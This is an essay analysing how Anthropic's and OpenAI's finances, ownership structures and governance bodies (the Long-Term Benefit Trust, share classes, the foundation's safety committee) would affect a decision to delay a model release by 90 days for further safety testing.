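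Losing a few big customers could do more damage. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's $4.6 billion revenue in 2025, and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. The company has grown so much since then that the proportion may now be quite different.

### Computers the lab pays for anyway

A lab's costs don't fall much when its sales do, because it has committed to years of payments for computing capacity. In a September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. About 80% of that either can't be canceled or is owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, Dina writes, drawing on Reuters' reports. Spread evenly over ten years, that 80% comes to about $10 billion every 90 days, though the actual payments may well start lower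 and rise. Anthropic says of its deal with Google, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the total had reached $750 billion by October. Anthropic warns that if it fails to meet certain obligations, it could also default on other agreements, have to repay debts early and lose access to computers.

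During a 90-day delay, existing models would go on using most of this capacity, and the lab could use some of the rest for research or for testing the delayed model. Anthropic has underestimated its computing needs before, and a lab that is short of computers can use whatever a delay frees up. The commitments matter more in a long delay, or after several short ones, when income stops growing while the payments keep rising.

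### Who can afford to wait

Anthropic can easily afford a 90-day delay. It had about $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that its initial public offering (IPO) in November brought in a record $81.3 billion, and a private sale of shares another $26 billion. Some of the $81.3 billion may have gone to existing shareholders who also sold shares. The stock rose from $83 to $97.17 on its first day of trading, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

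The business has also started to cover its costs. After an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, it made an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 11%. The adjusted figures leave out some expenses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on the day of the listing that a stronger financial position would make it easier to do the right thing. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that models are safe. The money does help, since a company with this much cash doesn't have to launch a model to impress its next investor, but Anthropic now has shareholders who can sell on any trading day.

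OpenAI has less room to delay a release. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its annualised revenue (the current pace of sales as a yearly figure) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections.

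OpenAI has had trouble raising money. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It now wants no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If OpenAI delays a major model while it is raising this money, it may have to sell its shares for less, which would cost far more than the missed sales.

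Greg Brockman has made "time-discounted revenue" OpenAI's main goal before it goes public, according to Constantin's *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (2026). This measure gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that staff are meant to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of attracting more users.

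A 90-day delay barely reduces the present value of a sale unless the discount rate is very high. The greater problem for release decisions is that revenue doesn't account for harm to other people. Staff who pursue revenue will notice what a delay costs but have no figure for the harm it prevents. OpenAI's directors are barred from considering shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but that rule doesn't cover the employees who prepare the options directors choose from.

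### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Mills counts 69,800 words of warnings to investors in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In one warning that bears directly on release decisions, Anthropic says its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

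Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down how much it would give up for safety. If he is right, the filing may have helped sell the shares, but a costly delay would be a bigger shock to buyers.

Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The shares rose 17% on their first day, which gives no sign of such a discount, but nobody knows what investors would have paid if Anthropic were a conventional corporation.

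Commentators disagree about what should worry investors. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats caution as a possible cost to shareholders, and told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, treats the authority to pause a release as something investors should want the company to have, and wants them to check whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

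In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects instead that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. A prospectus is meant to inform investors of their financial risks, so harm to other people belongs in it only if that harm might also cost shareholders money.

### A 90-day delay in assumed numbers

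In this example, where all the numbers are assumptions, testers ask for 90 more days before a model is released. Waiting would cost the company $1.7 billion, which is about a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and nearly all of its adjusted operating profit. Customers would lose another $2 billion, the amount by which the model's value to them would have exceeded its price. The extra tests would lower the chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm, of which the company would bear $100 billion.

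The company gains from waiting if the chance of disaster falls by more than 1.7 percentage points, because waiting costs it $1.7 billion and a disaster would cost it $100 billion. For society as a whole, waiting costs $3.7 billion and the harm from a disaster is the full $1 trillion, so a fall of more than 0.37 points is enough.

Suppose the tests would cut the chance of the harm from 3% to 2%. By waiting, the company would save $1 billion on average but give up $1.7 billion, a net loss of $700 million. Customers would lose $2 billion. But other people would bear $900 billion of the harm, so they would save $9 billion on average, and society as a whole would be $6.3 billion better off. A board that considered only its shareholders' money would still launch without waiting. Shareholders' and society's interests conflict whenever the tests would cut the chance by between 0.37 and 1.7 percentage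 points, and agree outside that range.

The range could easily be wider. If half of the company's $1.7 billion loss is sales that go to a rival, society doesn't lose that half, and society's threshold drops to about 0.29 points. The calculation also treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the 1% chance, so they would want to delay the release for an even smaller improvement.

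### Liability, insurance and reputation

Anything that makes a disaster more expensive for the company lowers its threshold and brings it closer to society's.

| Company's loss in a $1 trillion disaster (assumed) | Fall in the chance of disaster needed for the company to gain from waiting |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1.7 points |
| $250 billion | 0.68 points |
| $460 billion | 0.37 points, the same as society |
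| $1 trillion | 0.17 points |

In the last row, a company that had to pay for all the harm would be more cautious than is best for society, because it would ignore the $2 billion its customers lose by waiting. To make the company's decision match society's interests, the law would also have to reward it for what its customers gain.

Liability works only if victims can prove which model caused the harm and the company can pay. Anthropic's cash would cover the $100 billion in the example, but not $1 trillion. It could sell shares to raise more, but they would be worth much less after a disaster.

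Insurance can help with the second problem if the premium depends on how safe the lab is. An insurer that charges less after another 90 days of tests gives the lab a reason to wait. With a flat premium, the lab has less reason to wait because the insurer bears part of the loss. If the insurer covered half of the company's $100 billion loss, the company's threshold would double to 3.4 points. Insurance may not be available for the worst cases. Nolan reported that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance therefore seems more useful for a data leak than for the trillion-dollar case.

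A damaged reputation can lose a company business even if no court rules against it. This risk also applies to OpenAI. Brockman said in an interview that most of its revenue now comes from business customers, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. A bank that finds a model leaking its data can stop using it and warn others. The bank has less reason to leave if the same model helps criminals attack a hospital, so a lab's need to keep its customers' trust protects those customers better than it protects other people.

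Caution can also damage a reputation. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or ask for extra contractual protection, according to Nolan.

### Whether safety pays

Defenders of the labs often say that safety and profit coincide, because nobody will buy from a company that causes a catastrophe. In the example, the company's threshold matches society's once a disaster costs the company about $460 billion, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading. So if shareholders expected a $1 trillion disaster to destroy more than a quarter of the company's value, they should want at least as much caution as the public does.

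That seems quite possible if everyone knows whose model was responsible. It is less likely if several labs' models were involved, a customer had altered the model, or investigators took years to find the cause.

Limited liability caps what shareholders gain when a delay reduces the risk of disaster, because they can lose only what their shares are worth. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, lowering the chance of ruin by a tenth of a percentage point is worth at most $1.75 billion to them. That limit is the same whether the disaster would do $2 trillion of harm or $200 trillion, although the second would be a hundred times worse for the public.

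The value of being first can outweigh all of this. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have its models build better models, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If a 90-day delay lowers the lab's chance of winning a $1 trillion market by one percentage point, the cost of waiting rises by $10 billion and the company's threshold rises from 1.7 to 11.7 points. Society's threshold doesn't change if an equally careful rival wins the market instead. This seems the most serious reason to doubt that safety and profit coincide, because it applies even to a company that would lose a lot of money in a disaster.

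Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that Anthropic's share price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors would then have reason to pressure the company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports one early case, in which the shares opened about 7% higher after the company announced on November 30 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. At the company's first-day value, 7% is about $120 billion, or 70 times the assumed cost of the 90-day delay.

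Investors may have had reasons other than safety for paying $120 billion. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may have convinced buyers that it was ahead. In the same announcement, Amodei asked for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals as well, and the delay took no product off the market. Investors evidently don't punish every delay, but they may be less tolerant when a lab holds back a model that customers are waiting for.

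The value of a delay to investors also depends on how long they plan to hold their shares. An investor who plans to sell within a year has little reason to care about harm that would appear in five years, unless the risk of that harm lowers the price buyers will pay. Buyers can't judge how much less to pay because they haven't seen the company's test results.

### Shareholders who own everything else too

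A more hopeful argument is that many investors should want a lab to be more careful than its profits alone would justify, because they own shares across the whole stock market. If the lab's model damages banks, hospitals and factories, they lose money on those companies too. Writers on corporate governance call the largest of these investors universal owners.

Under the same assumed numbers, a pension fund that owns 1% of the lab and 1% of every other listed company would lose 1% of $400 billion in a disaster and 1% of about $2.4 billion from the delay. This assumes that a third of the harm to others, and a third of the customers' loss from waiting, falls on those other companies. The fund gains from waiting if the chance of disaster falls by more than about 0.6 percentage points, a threshold much closer to society's 0.37 than to the company's 1.7. If the fund also owns shares in the rival,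 it recovers some of the lab's lost sales and has even less reason to hurry.

The argument is sound but limited, and such investors have little power at Anthropic. The founders hold a majority of the votes on general matters. In November the company was not yet in the S&P 500, so funds that track that index didn't own it. Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and individuals often own just a few stocks. Even a true universal owner would ignore any harm that doesn't lower share prices, and would consider a death only for its effect on company profits.

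### Shareholders who are also suppliers

People who buy Anthropic's shares on the market make money only if the price rises. The cloud partners that invested in Anthropic also sell it computing power, and they receive much of that revenue whether or not a model comes out on time.

Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to The State of AI, an industry website, so it would bear about $240 million of the $1.7 billion in the example. Anthropic has also committed to spend $111.1 billion with Google over seven to ten years, which is at least $2.7 billion every 90 days if the payments are spread evenly. Some of the customers who gave up on the delayed model would presumably switch to Google's Gemini, so Google might gain more than it lost.

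Suppliers have more to lose from a disaster. If Anthropic went bankrupt, Google would lose its shares and the remaining payments. Amazon, with $110 billion of commitments, is in a similar position, and Broadcom is linked to $161.2 billion of equipment leases. In this respect these companies resemble lenders, who gain little from a borrower's boldest bets and want it to stay solvent. They have good reason to accept a 90-day delay and to oppose one long enough to threaten the payments. A long delay would hurt SpaceX sooner, since Anthropic can cancel most of its agreements with xAI, which could be worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, according to Dina.

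Suppliers that own shares in Anthropic can't easily vote for what they want, because their shares are non-voting. Anthropic explains in its prospectus that these shares generally gain votes only when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. These suppliers get their influence from their supply contracts, for example when Anthropic needs more capacity or easier terms.

### Employees' shares

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, and each of the seven founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR. If the first figure leaves out the founders, the average employee holds about $44 million in shares, though individual holdings must vary enormously. A 1% fall in the share price would cost the average employee about $440,000. Testers who ask for a 90-day delay may be among the employees who would lose money if the delay lowered the share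 price.

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Anyone who kept the rest has most of their wealth in one company. They have a strong reason to avoid a disaster, but also a reason to want good news before they next sell. Sarah Kreps of Cornell expects the new fortunes to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company.

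The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to the Associated Press. This reduces what they personally gain from an early launch, but they still have a reason to care about the share price, because a higher price would let them give more to good causes.

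## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the power to choose the board

Anthropic's founders, employees, suppliers and public shareholders can gain or lose money when a model's release date changes. The company designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that the trustees would have no such financial stake. The trust holds a single share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees choose directors.

The power to appoint directors is different from a veto over releases, which would let its holder read the test results and forbid a launch. Directors decide for themselves whether to stop a launch, or even whether to discuss it. Whoever appoints them can influence many decisions over several years, but only indirectly.

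Accounts of the trust sometimes confuse its power to choose directors with power over company decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important company decisions. The prospectus Anthropic filed four days later rules this out for most purposes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and that they influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. However, the trust must approve certain risk reports.

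### Trustees without a stake

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. Anthropic's trust is a Delaware purpose trust, so its trustees instead serve a stated purpose, which is the company's mission. Because the trust has no such beneficiaries, someone else must have the right to hold the trustees to that purpose.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company amended its charter in 2023, at the end of a funding round, to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The company wanted directors to have a reason to balance investors' interests against the public benefit in decisions whose consequences would "reach far beyond Anthropic".

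The trust has five seats, one of them vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026. According to Zinner, the trustees appoint new members by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Shareholders have no vote on any of this, which protects the trustees from investors who want a faster launch but also means that trustees who became lazy, or too friendly with management, could keep reappointing one another.

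Neil "Buddy" Shah, who has led global health organisations, chairs the trust. Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who helped lead California's working group on frontier AI, and later that of Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. In October 2026 the trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

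Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic's description of the trust lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. How much it matters depends on the trustees' job. They would need technical knowledge to judge whether 90 more days of tests could reveal deception in a model, but choosing a director who will insist on hearing the testers out mostly requires being a good judge of character. A former central banker may well be better at that than a machine learning researcher.

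### From one seat to four

At first the trust could elect only one of five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who advised the company, says the number would rise to two and then three, either with time or when Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which draws on versions of the charter obtained from Delaware, quotes one such milestone, which would be met when the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. By November 2024 Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion.

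Tying the trust's power to fundraising makes some sense, because pressure from investors grows as they put in more money. It also meant that the trust's majority came after the investors' money.

The board eventually grew to seven members, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of them. Jay Kreps, a software executive, left the board in May. On October 7, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed three directors elected by the trust: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, who had worked in Donald Trump's first White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was empty. Of the other three directors, the common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and a class of investors elected Yasmin Razavi.

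The empty seat mattered because the chief executive breaks ties on the board, under a rule that loops found in the charter. If the board had split three to three over a launch that autumn, Dario Amodei would have decided it. So for some months the trust was entitled to a majority of the board but didn't have one, and the vacancy favored management.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic rewrote its charter for the November 2026 listing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* had reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders. The result is five classes of common stock, which Anthropic lists on the cover of its prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one class was for sale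 in the public offering.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
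| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |

"General votes" are votes on matters put to all shareholders, such as shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. The founders keep 50.1% of these votes for as long as the Class F share exists, however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. Issuing more shares would dilute only the other shareholders' votes.

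Amazon and Google together own 28% of the stock and have no general votes. Any votes their shares gain when sold come out of the 49.9% of the vote already divided among the public.

The founders vote the Class F share as a group. According to Popular AI, if a majority of the remaining founders can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. A disagreement among the founders would therefore give public investors real power over general votes, at least until a majority of the founders agreed again.

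### The seventh director

The founders and the trust vote for different seats on Anthropic's new board. According to the Associated Press, the trust elects three directors directly, and shareholders elect three more by a general vote, which the founders can win without anyone else's support. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to seat or remove that person. The Associated Press reports that the founders will probably control this committee.

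The trust has three of the board's seven seats, the founders have three, and the two sides have to agree on the seventh director. Anthropic can say that the trust elects a majority only because it counts that director as one of the trust's. If the committee refuses the trust's nominee, employees can get a vote in the dispute through their Class E shares.

Founders can sit on the nominating committee because Nasdaq, where the shares trade, exempts a "controlled company" from its usual expectation that listed companies have independent directors on that committee. A controlled company is one where a single holder chooses most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the committee. The trust's power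 to choose most of the board therefore makes it legally possible for a founder to help block the trust's choice for the seat that gives it a majority.

One innocent explanation is that a company with two power centres needs a way to find a director both can work with. A committee of independent directors could also have found one.

### Who can change the trust, and who can enforce it

From the start, Anthropic let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, quotes the company's lawyers, who called this "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders. The critique warns that investors could use this provision to strip the trust of its power as soon as the trust cost them money.

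For years outsiders couldn't check how large the majority had to be, because the trust agreement was secret. The charter in force in early October 2026 didn't include the figure. Its procedure for turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as a supermajority (a set proportion above half) of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any way of overriding the trustees must be in the trust agreement.

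Anthropic filed that agreement later in the month. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust, but only if the employees support them. Public investors seem to have lost much of the power that worried the early critics. If the agreement counts votes the way a general shareholder vote does, no supermajority is possible without the founders, because everyone else combined has only 49.9% of the votes.

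The agreement also lets the trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company that holds the Class F share go to court if the trustees neglect their purpose. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can sue only if they, individually or as a group, have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year and keep holding them until the lawsuit ends. The calculation excludes the Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

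That is a lot of stock. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares that make up 28% of the company, so shares with general votes make up at most 72%. At the company's $1.75 trillion value after its first day of trading, a tenth of those voting shares would cost up to $126 billion. Anyone who bought in the public offering would also have to wait until November 2027. By comparison, shareholders need only $2 million in stock to sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance the company's interests.

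Employees could perhaps reach 10% together, since their shares are worth an estimated $232 billion, but those who joined the suit would have to keep most of their wealth in Anthropic until the case ended. In practice, only the trust itself, the company it oversees and the founders can enforce the trust. Its named enforcers include no equivalent of the attorney general, who can step in when a charity's directors and managers become too close.

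### If the trustees want the 90 days

Suppose Anthropic's management wants to launch a model now, and the trustees think the testers should have their 90 days.

Before the trustees can respond to a dispute over a model release, they have to learn about it. Under the 2023 charter, the trust received advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, but a launch that management approves by itself isn't a board action. Trustees might hear about the dispute from a director or from managers who want their advice, or they might learn about the new model only when the public does.

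If the trustees hear about a release in time, they can tell management that they object. Managers don't have to comply, but they have some reason to listen if they expect to deal with the same trustees for years.

The trustees can also ask the directors they elected to raise the matter. Two of those directors, Liddell and Narasimhan, were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee in October, so the trust's directors are well placed to ask about test results. But directors can't simply follow the trustees' wishes, because the law requires them to balance the competing interests themselves.

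On a full board of seven, delaying the launch takes four votes. If the trust's three directors all favour waiting and the founders' three all favour launching, the seventh director decides.

The trust's power to remove directors is of limited use here. If one of its three directors wants to launch, the trustees can replace that person and gain a vote. But if all three already agree with the trustees, the vote they still need is the seventh director's, and they can't remove that director without the committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the board have to go through the effort of removing directors, and "they may not be ...".

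Replacing a director is also slow, while management can launch a model in an afternoon. The trustees might dismiss a director within days, but they would then have to find someone suitable who would join the board during a dispute with management, and the new director would have to study the findings before voting. The trust's fourth seat was still empty in October, more than four months after Kreps left. The trustees may have been waiting for the new charter, and they would surely move faster in an emergency. Even so, the vacancy had already lasted longer than the time the testers are asking for.

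If four directors did agree, they could not only delay a model but also dismiss the chief executive. The possibility of dismissal is probably the trust's strongest source of influence, but it would be a drastic step to take over a 90-day delay.

The trustees would do better to act long before the dispute. They could choose directors who want a standing rule that every major launch needs the board's approval. If management may launch unless the board objects, the directors who want to wait need four votes to stop it. The rule would instead require four votes to launch, so a three-to-three split with one seat empty would block the release, unless the chief executive could still break ties. Kevin Frazier read the prospectus and found no explicit rule that management must defer to the board on a release, which suggests that Anthropic's trustees are in the weaker position for now.

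### The warning from Ben & Jerry's

Most critics of mission guardians fear that they will do too little, but Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that guardians may also do too much. The paper is about guardians who choose their own successors and can override investors. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals" because nobody can dismiss them for bad work, and nobody can pay them for good work when the goal is as open-ended as benefiting humanity.

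OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's appear to be the only companies with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the outset. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have mission-minded owners but no outside investors to override. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do have outside investors, but the bodies that control them have missions that fit well with making money.

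When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the ice cream maker its own board, controlled by independent directors who would pick their successors. Unilever ran the operations and finances, but the independent directors could override it to protect the "social mission" and the integrity of the brand. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

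In July 2021 the board, led by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Some customers boycotted Unilever in response, and several US states sold their Unilever securities. An activist investor and courts in the US and Israel also became involved. Fried and Reiter write that during the dispute Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and that its chief executive resigned.

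The directors had wanted to end ice cream sales in Israel and the territories it controls, but their decision led Unilever in 2022 to give the Israeli licensee everything it needed to continue those sales permanently. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", meaning that guardians harm the investors and also set back the mission as the guardians themselves understand it. They don't count harm to investors alone as a failure, since a guardian who costs investors money but advances the mission is doing the job. They see the same double failure in the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

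The 90-day delay could cause double trouble at Anthropic, harming both investors and the public. Suppose the trust's directors force the delay, the founders are furious, and some of the best engineers leave for a lab that tests less. Investors would lose money, and the next dangerous model would come from a less careful company. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic may have avoided trouble so far because investors could fire its guardians through what they call a "kill switch". They add that the switch makes the guardians more likely to do too little.

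Two failures are very few to generalise from, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely. Ben & Jerry's, their main case, went about 20 years without a public breakdown. Its eventual failure may show that it is dangerous to give guardians enough power to start a dispute but too little to win it. The directors' decision backfired because Unilever kept enough control to make its own arrangement with the licensee. Guardians with more power over licences might have ended the sales, though at a still higher cost to investors.

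This reading should worry Anthropic more, because its trust is in a similar position. The trustees could contest a launch by removing the directors they chose, and still lose because the seventh director sided with management.

The cases differ in other ways. The directors of Ben & Jerry's could announce a decision themselves, while Anthropic's trustees have to persuade directors who also have duties to shareholders. That makes a reckless decision by the trustees less likely to become company policy. The size of the external costs is different too. Selling ice cream in a disputed territory does not endanger millions of bystanders, so an error in the direction of caution costs society relatively more at an ice cream maker than at an AI lab. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians inside AI companies could benefit society, given how little governments can do to regulate such a fast-moving technology,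 and they say they don't know whether OpenAI's are desirable overall. (Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

Their other argument against relying on guardians is that if only one or two labs have them, the rest will rush to take the business those labs turn down. In the 90-day case, this argument holds for a danger that the rival's model shares, but not for a fault specific to this model.

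### Do the founders keep control?

The opposite criticism is that Anthropic's trust gives outsiders a false impression of independence. The general form of this criticism, which Fried and Reiter describe as the standard critique, is that guardians give in because the company depends on investors' money, on deals with larger technology firms, and on the goodwill of its founders and staff. They cite a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, which argues that employees paid in shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders", will care more about profit than about the mission.

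Anthropic's new charter weakens part of this criticism, because public investors can't outvote the founders and big suppliers mostly have no votes, so neither can force a launch through a shareholder vote. But it strengthens another part, because the founders can fill three board seats and will probably control the committee that has to accept the seventh director. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust altogether. Some of the people with the most money at stake can therefore override the financially disinterested trustees.

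Anthropic argues in its prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They built the company around that mission and have promised to give away most of their wealth. People who trust the founders will see the Class F share as the mission's best protection, because it stops a hostile shareholder from taking over the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust offers little reassurance to those who don't, because it can block a seventh director friendly to the founders but can't impose its own choice.

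A better defence is that the founders and the trust can check each other, whatever their character. If the founders became greedy, they would still face three directors they hadn't chosen, two of whom oversee safety. If the trustees became reckless in the way Fried and Reiter fear, they couldn't take over the company, because they would need the founders' side to accept their seventh director. Both sides therefore have a reason to look for a sensible seventh director whom the other can accept, and such a director would be useful when testers ask for 90 days.

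This defence seems right about slow decisions, such as who should be chief executive in five years or whether to change the company's purpose, because a deadlock leaves things as they are and the wait hurts nobody. It is weaker for releases, because management keeps running the company, including launching models, while the board is deadlocked. Two bodies that can block each other protect the public only if a launch needs permission from both. Sharma is right to want to know in advance how Anthropic would settle a disagreement among managers, board and trust.

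The balance will shift as the founders leave. KSL reports that once most of them have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms. This is an old defence against hostile takeovers, since a buyer can't replace the whole board in one election. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Anthropic has also planned for someone with no commitment to its mission getting hold of the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit if that happened.

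Several of the founders are still fairly young, so the trust may not be at its strongest for a decade or two. But the company expects its most consequential models much sooner.

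## OpenAI's foundation and the power to halt a release

The OpenAI Foundation can veto a launch itself through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whereas Anthropic's trustees must rely on the directors they choose to stop a dangerous one.

A veto is only useful if its holder learns of a danger in time and has staff who can check management's account of it. The holder must also be independent enough to refuse a release and able to maintain that refusal however employees, investors and managers respond. OpenAI's nonprofit board failed to meet the last condition in November 2023, even though it had greater legal powers then than it has today.

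### The dismissal of November 2023

In 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled the commercial company, including its management, and investors had no say in who sat on the board. On November 17 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. He returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

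Nobody had the legal power to overrule the board, but employees and investors could make its decision too damaging to uphold. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire him. Microsoft was also OpenAI's biggest investor and supplied its computers. Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, as well as loyalty to him, because his dismissal put in doubt a deal in which they were about to sell shares. The directors couldn't make employees work for the chief executive they chose, so holding out might have left them in charge of a lab with hardly any researchers.

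An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about AI safety, so the episode is weaker evidence about release decisions than it first appears. Delaying a model for 90 days is also a much milder step than firing a popular chief executive. The directors could defend a delay with test results, whereas in 2023 they told the staff little beyond their remark about candor.

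Still, a board that can't trust its chief executive will struggle to use a veto, because it depends on managers for most of what it knows about a model. Witnesses described distrust of Altman at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Ilya Sutskever, then a director, said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said Altman did not always tell the truth.

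Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert witness, said that a board cannot accept such conduct if it happened, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk lost the case, and the claim about the review remains an allegation. But a board in that position couldn't have vetoed the release, because it wouldn't have known it had a decision to make.

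### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit, which would have become a separate charity for causes such as health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed for changes, and in October 2025 both agreed not to oppose a revised plan. Not For Private Gain compared the old structure with the proposal and the outcome.

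| | Before (2019–2025) | Proposal (December 2024) | Outcome (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Full, including management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints and removes directors; approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9–19%, by press reports | 26%, plus a possible further grant of shares |
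| Special right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No |

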